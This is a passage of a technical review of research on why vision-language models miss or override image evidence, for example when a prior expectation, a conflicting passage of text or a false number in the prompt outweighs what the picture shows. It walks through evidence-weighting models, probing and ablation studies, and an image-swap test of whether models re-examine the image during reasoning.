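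Other results suggest that expectation was part of the reason models overrode the image. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and adding the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered it by two to six points. An earlier version of *Vision Language Models are Biased* reported that telling models to double-check, or to rely only on details in the image, raised counting accuracy by just two points on average. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40 percent, then fell as reasoning got longer. The decline may be partly because harder questions tend to draw longer reasoning.

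The expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed the number in one cell. The models often gave the number that the surrounding cells implied, which they could not have learned from text on the internet.

### Whether examples can correct the error

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to tell whether a model lacks a skill or has it but expectation suppresses it. In-context learning means putting solved examples in the prompt without retraining the model. A few pictures of other animals with their visible legs counted should help a model that can count legs but recalls the usual number instead, and should do little for one that can't count them.

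The test covered leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, and the directions objects face and their relative positions. Altered images made up 44 percent of the test, and the rest were ordinary. When given no examples, five open models of about 30 billion parameters had accuracies ranging from 44.1 percent for Qwen3.5 to 75.2 percent for Gemma-4. These scores aren't comparable with the 17 percent above, because this test included ordinary images and easier tasks. On leg counting alone, Gemma-4 scored 40.9 percent even with ordinary animals included, so the problem persists in at least one 2026 model. Wang and colleagues did not test the commercial frontier models.

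Sixteen examples raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose 15.1 points on altered images and fell 1.6 points on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the examples taught more than the answer format, because learning the format alone would have raised accuracy equally on both kinds of image. But accuracy on ordinary images was already near its maximum and could not have risen much, which weakens this argument.

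Their masking experiment is better evidence. They found the image tokens that decoded to words such as "peacock" and blocked the model from using them as it answered. With no examples in the prompt, blocking these tokens raised Gemma-4's leg-counting accuracy from 40.9 to 58.8 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B's by 14.2 points. It helped more than blocking the same number of random tokens on all five tasks. Recognising the animal therefore causes some of the counting errors.

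The examples may help by changing what the model expects rather than by making it use the image more. Where possible, half of them showed altered images, which is evidence that odd animals are common in this test. Suppose a model starts with odds of 200 to 1 that a peacock has two legs, and the picture favours three legs by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 1 for two legs. If the examples reduce the starting odds to 2 to 1, the same picture gives odds of 10 to 1 for three legs. A weaker expectation could also explain why the two larger models lost six or seven points on ordinary animals in the counting task. A changed expectation could accompany the shift in attention that Wang and colleagues found, from the tokens for the animal to the tokens for its legs. Examples showing only ordinary animals would help separate the explanations.

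Some errors do come from a missing skill. The examples helped less for animals with four or five legs, and they gave erratic results for 8 to 16 plain shapes, where knowledge of animals could not interfere. For 10 and 15 shapes, accuracy was lower with the examples than without them.

### How people combine sight and touch

Research on human perception offers a precise way to describe such conflicts. In one classic experiment, people judged the height of a raised ridge, about 55 millimetres, that they could see, feel or both. The experimenters first measured how variable each sense's estimates were, then predicted how much each would contribute when people used both. The best combination, which gives the least variable estimate, weights each sense by its reliability:

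w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²), w_H = 1 − w_V,

where σ_V² and σ_H² are the variances of the estimates from vision and touch.

With a clear view, people could detect a height difference of about 4 percent by sight and 8.5 percent by touch, so the formula gives vision a weight of 0.82. Heavy visual noise raised the smallest difference they could see to about 20 percent, which lowers vision's weight to 0.15. When the ridge looked up to six millimetres taller or shorter than it felt, people's judgements fell close to the weighted averages the formula predicted. They relied mostly on sight when the view was clear and mostly on touch when it was very noisy.

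People can combine the senses in this way without noticing that the senses disagree. The two heights in the experiment never differed by more than 11 percent, so it did not test larger conflicts, in which people may discount one sense altogether.

### A weighted sum for images and text

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, adapted this approach to VLMs. Suppose a photograph shows a blue sky, an accompanying passage describes an overcast grey one, and the question is "what color is the sky?" A model can't answer with an average of blue and grey, so they measured its preference as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

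s_J = log [ P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q) ].

Here t is the text, v is the image and q is the question. The text supports the answer a_T ("grey"), and the image supports a_V ("blue"). A positive s_J favours a_T.

By Bayes' rule, s_J is the log-odds before any evidence, π₀, plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the text and image together. If the text and the image are independent sources of evidence once the answer is fixed, that second part splits in two:

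s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀.

All three parts are measurable. The model's preference when it has only the question gives π₀. Its preference with the question and the text gives s_T, and subtracting π₀ leaves the text evidence, e_T = s_T − π₀. The same procedure with the image alone gives e_V, which is normally negative because the image favours the other answer. Barua and colleagues then allow the model to give each source too much or too little weight:

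s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀.

A weight of one means evidence shifts the log-odds as much when combined with other evidence as it does alone. In the ridge experiment, noise changed the weights, but here blurring the image moves e_V towards zero while β_V stays the same.

A model can favor the text's answer even when it gives the image more weight, because the outcome also depends on how strong the evidence from each source is. Suppose the text evidence is +4 with a weight of 0.8, the image evidence is −2 with a weight of 1.0, and the model starts with no preference. The total is 3.2 − 2.0 = +1.2, and the probability of the text's answer is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or 77 percent.

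| Invented case | Text contribution | Image contribution | Total | Probability of the text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear text, clear image | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 1.0 × −2 = −2.0 | +1.2 | 77% |
| Vague text, clear image | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 1.0 × −2 = −2.0 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Clear text, blurred image | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 1.0 × −0.5 = −0.5 | +2.7 | 94% |

### How well the sum predicts answers

Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 items with conflicting text and images, drawn from scanned documents, everyday photographs and street scenes. They blurred each image at five levels and replaced between 20 and 100 percent of the words in each passage with random ones. Including the clean versions, each item had 36 combinations of image and text. They fitted the two weights using only combinations in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the answers to new items in which both were degraded.

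The table gives R², the share of the variation in s_J that each rule predicted, for four small open models.

| Model | More confident source only | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The weighted sum clearly beat the rule of following whichever source made the model more confident, which indicates that the weaker source still influenced the answers. Adding a term for interaction between the text and the image raised R² by at most 0.001. Weights fitted on blur and random words also predicted the results when Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels and made the passages vaguer instead. For three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, R² was between 0.76 and 0.87.

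The fit concerns the relative probability of two supplied answers, which may differ from what a model would write freely. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two, their choices agreed with the sign of s_J 75 to 82 percent of the time, excluding the 20 to 25 percent of cases in which swapping the option letters changed a model's choice. The experiments varied the text and the image but not the prior expectation, so they provide little evidence about three-legged chickens.

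### "Blind faith in text"

Ailin Deng, Tri Cao and colleagues introduced the phrase "blind faith in text" in *Words or Vision* (2025). When text contradicted the image, most of the models they tested followed the text more than half the time, and Claude Haiku did so up to 87 percent of the time. Open models followed the text more than proprietary ones, and Claude Sonnet followed it least.

Barua and colleagues argue that such results need not mean that models give text too much weight. On undegraded inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence for every model and dataset. The researchers expected this, since the passage states the answer outright and the model has to interpret the picture. The totals below illustrate the effect for the street scenes. They follow from the fitted averages and include each model's small average prior.

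| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Text evidence | Image evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.84 | 0.59 | +3.2 | −1.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.48 | 0.71 | +4.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.77 | 0.61 | +7.3 | −1.9 | +3.9 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.46 | 0.82 | +5.8 | −1.9 | +1.2 |

All four totals favour the text, although Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V give more weight to the image. On scanned documents, Qwen3.5's average image evidence was stronger, at −3.0, and the same calculation gives an almost even result.

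This analysis explains which source a model follows, but it doesn't rule out credulity. The text evidence e_T measures how far a passage moves the model without other evidence. A model that believed everything it was told would have a very large e_T but ordinary weights. Taken at face value, Gemma3's average e_T of +7.3 means that one or two sentences shifted the odds by a factor of more than 1,000, which is more trust than any passage of unknown origin deserves. Measuring credulity would require comparing e_T with how often such passages are true.

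Following the text wasn't necessarily a mistake in this experiment either, because the question about the sky doesn't specify which source to trust. Barua and colleagues treat neither answer as correct.

### When a document is false

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) ran a similar analysis with questions that should be answerable from the image, such as "What animal is shown in the image?" Each of the 2,000 photographs came with a short document, as it might in a system that searches for relevant text before answering. The false version of the document replaced the right answer with a similar wrong one.

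| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight | Accuracy, true document | Accuracy, false document | Accuracy, image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.68 | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.94 | 94% | 44% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.23 | 94% | 32% | 75% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 1.32 | 93% | 24% | 68% |

The last column is derived from the gains that Basavaraj and Chandel report when they replace each answer with the model's answer without a document. They also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model from 2026, on 500 of the items. Its accuracy fell from 96.8 percent with true documents to 60.2 percent with false ones.

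An unweighted sum of the two sources predicted the four open models' preferences poorly, with R² between 0.35 and 0.56. When the weights were fitted item by item, all of them were below one in both studies, so each source moved the answer less when the other was present. Noisy measurements can artificially lower fitted weights, but Basavaraj and Chandel corrected for this and still got values between 0.59 and 0.90.

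Some answers matched a false document because the model favored that answer, not because it relied on the document. Basavaraj and Chandel paired the items so that, for example, one photograph showed a red bus with a document calling it blue, and the other showed a blue bus with a document calling it red. A model that answers "blue" both times prefers that answer whichever source supports it. This happened in 28 to 41 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. A test with only one direction of conflict would have wrongly attributed these answers to the image or the document.

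The open models followed the false document on 35 to 71 percent of the questions they answered correctly with a true one. Basavaraj and Chandel conclude that those correct answers were not grounded in the image, but their data suggest that many were. LLaVA-1.6 was right 75 percent of the time with the image alone and 32 percent of the time with a false document added, so on at least 43 percent of the items it could answer correctly from the image but got the answer wrong because the false document outweighed it.

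### Accepting the truth and its rival

A model can also recognise what a picture shows and still fail to reject a claim that conflicts with it. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a missing word in a caption. One caption read "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The photograph showed women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, and the text alone suggested "volleyball". The researchers then asked separate yes-or-no questions about the picture, including whether the women were playing soccer and whether they were playing volleyball.

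Every case in the comparison began with a wrong guess from the text. When the image did not correct the guess, four models still identified the true relationships 74 to 89 percent of the time, but they rejected the false ones only 16 to 30 percent of the time. When the image did correct it, they rejected the false ones 53 to 61 percent of the time. The models evidently often accepted conflicting claims about the same image, such as that the women were playing soccer and that they were playing volleyball.

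Because the right answer was always "yes" for true relationships and "no" for false ones, a general tendency to agree would produce high scores on questions about true relationships and low scores on questions about false ones. That tendency alone would not explain why rejection was so much more common when the image had corrected the guess.

Strong expectations from the text were also associated with more errors even when a model had answered all the yes-or-no questions correctly. When the text alone favoured the wrong word by at least 99 to 1, caption accuracy was two to eight points lower. Several groups had fewer than 100 cases, so any single difference could be chance, but accuracy was lower for all five models in this comparison. In a few cases, small rewordings that weakened the expectation, such as changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", changed the final word.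 Fang and colleagues built these cases to show that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is.

### Why weighing is not yet checking

A model that adds weighted evidence from the image meets the dependence condition for a check, since changing the picture changes its answer probabilities. It arguably meets the other two conditions as well, because e_V depends on how well each answer fits the picture, and a poor enough fit will change the output. On this view, checking an answer just means giving the image enough weight when combining the evidence.

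But a sum doesn't show whether the image and text conflict, which a check should detect. In the worked example, the total of +1.2 came from strong text evidence and an image that contradicted it. Text evidence of +1.5, weighted 0.8, gives the same total when the image is blank. The model gives the text's answer a probability of 77 percent in both cases, and the user can't tell that the image contradicted the text in one of them. A model that tested the text's claim against the image would respond differently to the two cases, for instance by reporting the disagreement in the first.

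Choosing between two answers also differs from testing one of them. Suppose the passage calls the sky grey, the rival answer is "blue", and the photograph shows a green sky. If both answers fit the picture equally badly, e_V is zero, as it would be for a blank image, and the model chooses "grey" because of the text. A test of "the sky is grey" has to measure how well that claim fits the picture and allow for neither answer fitting. The experiments only compare two supplied answers, so they can't detect a model that would have rejected both.

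Some models may respond to the disagreement itself. In InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, Basavaraj and Chandel found that the image's share of attention in the last third of the layers rose by about four percentage points when the document was false. They draw no causal conclusion, and both models still followed many false documents. A more direct experiment would strengthen the text and image evidence together so that the weighted total stayed the same. A model that only weighs the evidence should then keep giving the same answers, while one that also tests the text's claim should report a conflict or decline to answer more often as the contradiction grows.

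A program outside the model can make a crude version of the missing comparison. Basavaraj and Chandel asked each question with and without the document and withheld the answer if the two responses differed. With false documents, InternVL3 then answered 62 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 54 to 82 percent. When the document was true and the image was heavily blurred, the same rule discarded more than half of InternVL3's answers, although 97 percent of them had been right. A mismatch is a good reason to withhold a claim only if the model could see the image well enough to answer the question.

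## Where image evidence is lost inside the model

A VLM may call a blue banana yellow because the encoder did not record the blue, because the language model did not use that information, or because the language model used it but still gave yellow a higher probability. The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, but the remedies differ. A better encoder, for instance, helps only if the blue never reached the image tokens.

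### Missing, unused and overruled evidence

Evidence is missing if the image tokens would be the same for a blue banana and a yellow one. It is unused if the tokens differ but the difference has no effect on the answer. It is overruled if the banana's blue color raises the probability of the answer "blue" but text or an expectation outweighs it.

| Failure | Measurement that would identify it |
|---|---|
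| Missing | No classifier, however powerful, can tell blue from yellow in the image tokens |
| Unused | A classifier can read the colour, but changing the colour signal inside the model leaves the answer probabilities the same |
| Overruled | Changing the colour signal shifts the probabilities, and removing the competing influence brings back "blue" |

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared VLMs' answers with those of classifiers trained on the output of the encoder, the projector and the language model. This comparison can show at which stage image evidence is lost. If a classifier can read the colour from the projector's output but the model still gives the wrong colour, the evidence reached the language model. To tell whether it was unused or overruled there, researchers have to intervene inside the model.

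### What a probe can read from the image tokens

The classifiers in such studies are usually linear probes. For an internal vector h, a linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), where σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that the probe's output matches labels such as "blue" and "not blue", while the VLM stays fixed. If the probe also classifies new images accurately, the vectors encode colour in an easily readable form.

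A successful probe doesn't show that the VLM uses the information, because w is part of the probe and the VLM may not compute anything similar. The probe may also rely on a related cue, such as a visible sky. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since a more complex classifier might find it.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared open VLMs with direct readouts of their own vision encoders on tasks such as estimating depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The VLMs did much worse than the readouts, falling to near chance. But when the researchers probed the visual vectors at every layer, accuracy was similar to that of the encoder alone, so the information had survived.

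Tuning the prompt with up to ten learned vectors helped only a little. Fu and colleagues then retrained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and retraining the language model helped most. For these tasks, the evidence was present but the language model did not use it well. Matching a point across two pictures requires comparing patches with one another, and the model may never have learned to do this because ordinary captions seldom require it.

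*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes probes of the image vectors that the language model stores at each layer. These vectors could be used for several kinds of segmentation and matching, and those from the best layer worked better than the encoder's output. The study also found that some visual information inside the language model made perception worse.

A weak encoder doesn't always cause a wrong answer. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied three VLMs built on CLIP encoders. When the visual vectors contained less information about the surrounding image, the language model largely made up for it. A probe of the encoder alone can therefore overstate how much evidence is missing.

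### How many errors occur despite readable evidence

The logit lens is a way to read internal vectors without training a classifier. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the last layer's vector into a score for every word. An image token that covers a banana may then give "banana" or "yellow" a high score. The method can miss information that the model stores in a form unlike its output words, and a high score doesn't show that the token influenced the answer.

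Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, built a detector on this method. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. At each layer, they computed the share of competing words that ranked below the right one. For a traffic light, a token where "red" outranked nine of ten other colours scored 0.9. A small classifier combined the scores from all layers, and a second probe tested whether the model had located the object. The combined detector scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where chance is 0.5.

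The detector found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Because it makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, and let s be the rate at which the detector finds nothing when the evidence really is missing. The errors where it finds nothing must include at least s(1 − μ) of all errors. For LLaVA it found nothing in 15.6 percent, so

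1 − μ ≤ 0.156/s, and therefore μ ≥ 1 − 0.156/s.

They couldn't measure s, so they added noise to each object and used the rate at which the detector then found nothing. The published lower bound on μ is 77.5 percent for LLaVA, which implies a rate of about 0.69, and 61.0 percent for Qwen. Both bounds assume the detector finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. This assumption could fail if image tokens decode to a colour that usually goes with the object but that the encoder never recorded.

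The remaining errors aren't all cases of unused evidence, because the study's category of "utilization failures" also covers evidence that something else overruled. Increasing attention to the object's region gave the diagnosis some causal support, correcting 25.2 percent of the errors with detected evidence, compared with 12 percent of the others. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) also raised accuracy in models from four families by using masks to highlight relevant regions. Still, three quarters of the errors with detected evidence in the first study remained after attention was increased, so too little attention can't be the whole explanation.

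### Invented objects get attention too

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, tested the attention explanation on LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 photographs. In layers 20 to 27, where words for objects drew most on the image, the model attended to the image about as much when naming invented objects as when naming real ones, but the attended regions differed in content. When the model mentioned a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded the most attended image tokens to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a mobile phone, the most attended region was a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to a phone.

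Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that compares each object word with the words decoded from the three image tokens that received the most attention. It caught about 80 percent of invented objects, and about 79 percent of the words it flagged named invented objects. The three competing methods did worse on both measures.

They then masked the patches that the model had attended to most and had it describe the picture again. In about two thirds of cases the invented object disappeared, which suggests that an ambiguous patch had prompted it, as when a round, ceramic-looking area became a "bowl". In the other third, the object stayed and the model's attention moved to other patches. They attribute these cases to context, as when a model adds a microwave to a kitchen that has none. But the object's disappearance doesn't prove that the masked patch had prompted it, because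 the mask can also change the sentences that come before the object in the new description.

The three-way distinction doesn't fit absent objects well. A token that decodes to "counter" doesn't rule out a microwave elsewhere in the kitchen, and no single token shows that there isn't one. To conclude that there is no microwave, the model would have to combine evidence from the whole image.

### Heads that copy a false number

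Each layer of the language model runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with zero or an average. If the answer changes, it depended on that head under those conditions. If the answer stays the same, another head may have compensated. Other pathways can also compensate when an experimenter blocks attention to the image.

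Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, used ablation to study how models respond to false numbers in prompts. They asked three models with about seven billion parameters how many objects were in a picture and kept only the pictures the models counted correctly. They then asked the models to describe those pictures, overstating the number of objects by one to five. For a picture of three waterlilies, for example, the prompt was "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image".

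When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They accepted the false one in about 20 to 40 percent of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they accepted it in up to 80 to 90 percent of cases, regardless of the size of the error, and one response described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

The models had also been less certain of larger counts when asked directly, which could explain why they conformed. But the correlation between the probabilities from direct questioning and conformity on individual pictures was 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, 0.46 for Janus-Pro and only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision.

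Rudman and colleagues removed the heads one at a time and ranked them by how often removing them changed the false number to the true one. They then removed the top three heads in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models, replacing their outputs with averages. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
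|---|---|---|---|
| False number accepted, before | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| After removing random heads | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| After removing copying heads | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number given, before | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| After removing copying heads | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The paper's headline reduction of at least 40 percent is in percentage points. In relative terms, the removal eliminated 84 to 97 percent of these errors, but not all of them became correct answers. The share of responses with neither the false nor the true number rose from 5–12 percent to 19–26 percent, partly because some responses contained no number.

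Removing the same heads also reduced colour errors. When the prompt named a wrong colour, the error rate fell from 99 to 5 percent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 percent in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 percent in Janus-Pro. After the removal, 10 to 16 percent of responses named no colour, up from almost none.

Removal also made the models write numbers as words instead of digits far more often and give more attention to the image. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on plain counting questions rose by 4.4 points, while the other two models' accuracy changed by about one point. Qwen2-VL's accuracy at copying a sentence from the prompt fell from 100 to 96 percent. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

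Many of the copying heads were in the earliest layers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model but different vision systems, and they shared the top two heads and half of the top ten, so the copying seems to come mainly from the language model.

The image evidence was clearly available, since the models could count the objects when asked directly. With two to four objects, the false number probably overrode that evidence. The models were more likely to give the true number when the false one was further from it, so the picture must have affected their answers. With more than four objects, the size of the mismatch made no difference, so the false number may have kept the models from using the count at all. Researchers could help settle this by probing the models' internal states for the true number when the models give the false one.

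### When the image overrules knowledge

The opposite conflict occurs when a question asks for general knowledge and the picture shows something unusual. Lietzow and colleagues asked five models what colour an object usually is. Accuracy was 92 to 96 percent with ordinary pictures but fell to between 18 and 56 percent with recoloured ones, because the models often gave the pictured colour instead.

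To find the components involved, they used activation patching, which saves an internal vector from one run of the model and inserts it into another. The picture was the same in both runs and the question changed from "here" to "usually". Suppose the score for "red" minus the score for "blue" is −4 when the question is about the strawberry here, and +2 when it is about strawberries usually. If inserting one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run changes +2 to −1, the patch has covered half the distance:

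(−1 − 2) / (−4 − 2) = 0.5.

Patching shows that a vector can carry enough information to change the answer. It doesn't show that the model needs that vector, or that the component computed the information, since a late component might just pass on a finished answer. Lietzow and colleagues therefore also ablated the heads that had stood out, 2.5 to 4.8 percent of the total. Removing the heads that favoured the patched answer switched 68 to 96 percent of correct "usually" answers to the pictured colour, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of "here" answers. Removing the heads that opposed the patched answer switched at most 19.2 percent of the "usually" answers.

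The paper concludes that these models answer from the image by default and need a small group of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, to answer from knowledge. However, as the paper partly acknowledges, those heads might carry the instruction in the word "usually" rather than the knowledge itself. In a test that selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, removing those heads changed 1.8 to 40.6 percent of the answers based on the image. The models' use of the image therefore isn't always as robust as the main result suggests.

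A false number in the prompt and a fact learned in training thus seem to affect the answer through different parts of the model. The copying heads are concentrated in the early layers and the knowledge heads in the later ones. Neither study tested animals with extra legs, so it is unclear whether the knowledge heads also cause models to miscount legs.

### Predicting mirages from internal states

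In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues asked whether a model's internal states reveal a mirage when an image is present. Their label is a proxy based on two responses to the same question, one with the image and one without. The response with the image counts as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and as non-mirage if the model expresses uncertainty or says it can't answer without the image. They discarded cases where the model answered both times but the responses differed.

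They reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like label and another to a non-mirage label for the same picture, and they trained probes on these pairs. The table gives the probes' accuracy on three benchmarks combined, where chance is 50 percent.

| Model | Probe of states with the image | Probe of the change caused by the image | Response text only |
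|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 72.2% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.2% | 77.4% | 52.2% |

The states contain somewhat more information about the label than the text does, but the test sets had at most 100 examples. The scores in the middle column are high partly because that probe compares states with and without the image, and the label comes from comparing responses in the same way.

The label also depends on what the model does when the image is missing. The model could process the image the same way for two wordings of a question, yet the labels would differ if only one wording led it to refuse when the image is missing. The probes may therefore detect how readily a question draws a refusal. The study found no signal in the encoder or projector, but the matched pairs couldn't have produced one there, because both questions in a pair use the same image and the encoder in a standard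 VLM doesn't receive the question.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that textual biases and false internal images both cause mirages. Their main evidence for distinguishing the two is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions with little helpful text. Another AI model classified 98 percent of the VQA-RAD questions behind mirage-like responses as needing the image, compared with 58 and 50 percent on the other two benchmarks.

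They also measured how much a question's text helps the model find the right answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD and positive on the other two, so the wording of the radiology questions didn't help the model. But training the probes only on questions that seemed to need the image didn't help, as it should have if a mixture of two mechanisms had confused them. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not observe a false image inside a model. They call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational.

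### Finding the prior and removing it

Steering adds a vector to a model's internal state, or subtracts one, while the model runs. If a small vector changes the answer and a random vector of the same size doesn't, the effect depends on the vector's direction and not only its size. This doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to decide its answer.

In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) steered four models with about eight billion parameters each. The models had to find a target in a software screenshot and choose among four regions, while the prompt stated or suggested that the target had earlier been in a different region. Models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 4.1 to 33.5 percent of all tasks when this false hint was added, and on 1.5 to 3.7 percent when an irrelevant sentence was added. With the false hint, 69 to 99 percent of these switches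 were to the region in the hint.

For each screenshot, the researchers subtracted the model's internal state after the irrelevant sentence from its state after the hint, and called the difference Δz. From many of these differences, they extracted the 32 directions that accounted for most of the variation between examples. These directions make up 0.78 percent of the available dimensions, but on new screenshots they captured 50 to 64 percent of Δz's squared length. Directions fitted to shuffled data, in which the two states came from different screenshots, captured 38 to 51 percent.

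Better identification did not lead to better correction. The edit was

z′ = z − 0.25 P Δz,

where z is the state after the hint and P keeps only the part of Δz that lies along 16 fitted directions. The researchers applied it to 66 cases in which the hint had caused the error. The properly fitted directions restored 60 correct answers and the shuffled ones restored 59. A random edit of the same size restored seven.

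An edit removes a direction only to the extent that a particular example contains it. If one method finds directions a and b, another finds a and c, and the hint moves the state almost entirely along a, both methods make nearly the same edit, although half of their directions differ. Gong and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where between 66 and 85 percent of the shuffled edit lay along the properly fitted directions. When each was scaled to the size of the original edit, that part alone restored 59 answers and the remainder restored 20.

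One set of directions can describe the effect of a false hint more accurately than another and still be no better at undoing it. A study that finds a "prior direction" therefore has to test separately whether removing it changes the answer. The restored answers also don't prove that the visual evidence remained in the model's state despite the hint. Each edit uses the state from the run with the irrelevant sentence, in which the model answered correctly, so the edit may partly copy in the right answer. The method also can't yet correct a deployed model, because it needs that second run, which a deployed model doesn't have.

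### Which failure occurs in which task

The studies support different diagnoses for different tasks, mostly in models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters.

| Task | Best-supported failure | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and matching points | Unused | The language model may lack the skill |
| Colour, material and shape in photographs | Unused or overruled | The detector can't separate the two |
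| Overstated counts, two to four objects | Overruled by the prompt | No one probed for the true count |
| Overstated counts, more than four objects | Unused or overruled | The prompt may prevent counting |
| False hint about a screenshot | Probably overruled | The edit may copy in the answer |
| Invented objects in descriptions | Ambiguous evidence or context | Evidence of absence has no single location |

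Missing evidence is not the best explanation for any of these tasks, but this is partly because of how the cases were chosen. Rudman and colleagues kept only pictures that the models could count, and Gong and colleagues used only cases that the models got right without the hint. Veikherman and colleagues asked about properties that are usually visible at a glance. Tests with small text, distant objects or faint marks on a scan could give a different result.

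None of these studies found a component that compares a claim with the image. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, an outside program compares the word with the image region. The model still produces the invented word, which suggests that it makes no effective comparison of its own. The copying heads and the knowledge heads affect which source the model follows, but a model could follow one source without detecting that the sources disagree.

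Pictures of two to four objects may be the best place to look for heads that cause correction, because the models often rejected a false number for those pictures. Rudman and colleagues searched instead for heads that cause copying. An experimenter could vary the stated number and the pictured number independently and look for a component whose activity depends on whether they match, whatever the numbers are. Removing that component should make the model accept false numbers without changing its answers to plain counting questions.

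## Whether "let me check the image again" is a check

Researchers have not found a component inside a VLM that compares a claim with the image, but a model could still make the comparison in its written reasoning. Thinking models often write phrases like "let me check the image again" partway through their reasoning, but a model can learn such phrases from text without learning to re-examine the image.

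### Swapping the image

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, the image-swapping study mentioned earlier, is by Chufan Shi, Cheng Yang and colleagues. Their test, VisualSwap, has three steps:

1. The model receives image A and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The experimenters replace A with a similar image, B, that has a different correct answer. They keep the model's reasoning and add "Wait, let me check the figure again".
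3. The model continues from that sentence. Its final answer counts as correct only if it is right for B.

In one pair, a line crosses two parallel lines, and the marked angle is 60 degrees in A and 50 degrees in B, so the correct answer is 120 degrees in A and 130 degrees in B. A model that processes the image again should read the new label, while one that relies on its earlier text will subtract 60 from 180 again.

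The benchmark, VS-Bench, has 800 image pairs, 200 from each of four existing tests of mathematics and university subjects. In each pair, image B comes from the original test, and annotators used an image generator to make image A from it. Five volunteers each looked at 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time. Their task was easier than the models' because they had both images to compare.

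Shi and colleagues tested 15 open models. The table shows accuracy with and without a swap for the six models that have both an instruct and a thinking variant. Losses are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Instruct | Loss | Thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 22.5 | 76.0% → 36.6% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5% → 49.6% | 20.9 | 81.1% → 26.6% | 54.5 |
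| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 17.9 | 84.9% → 36.6% | 48.3 |
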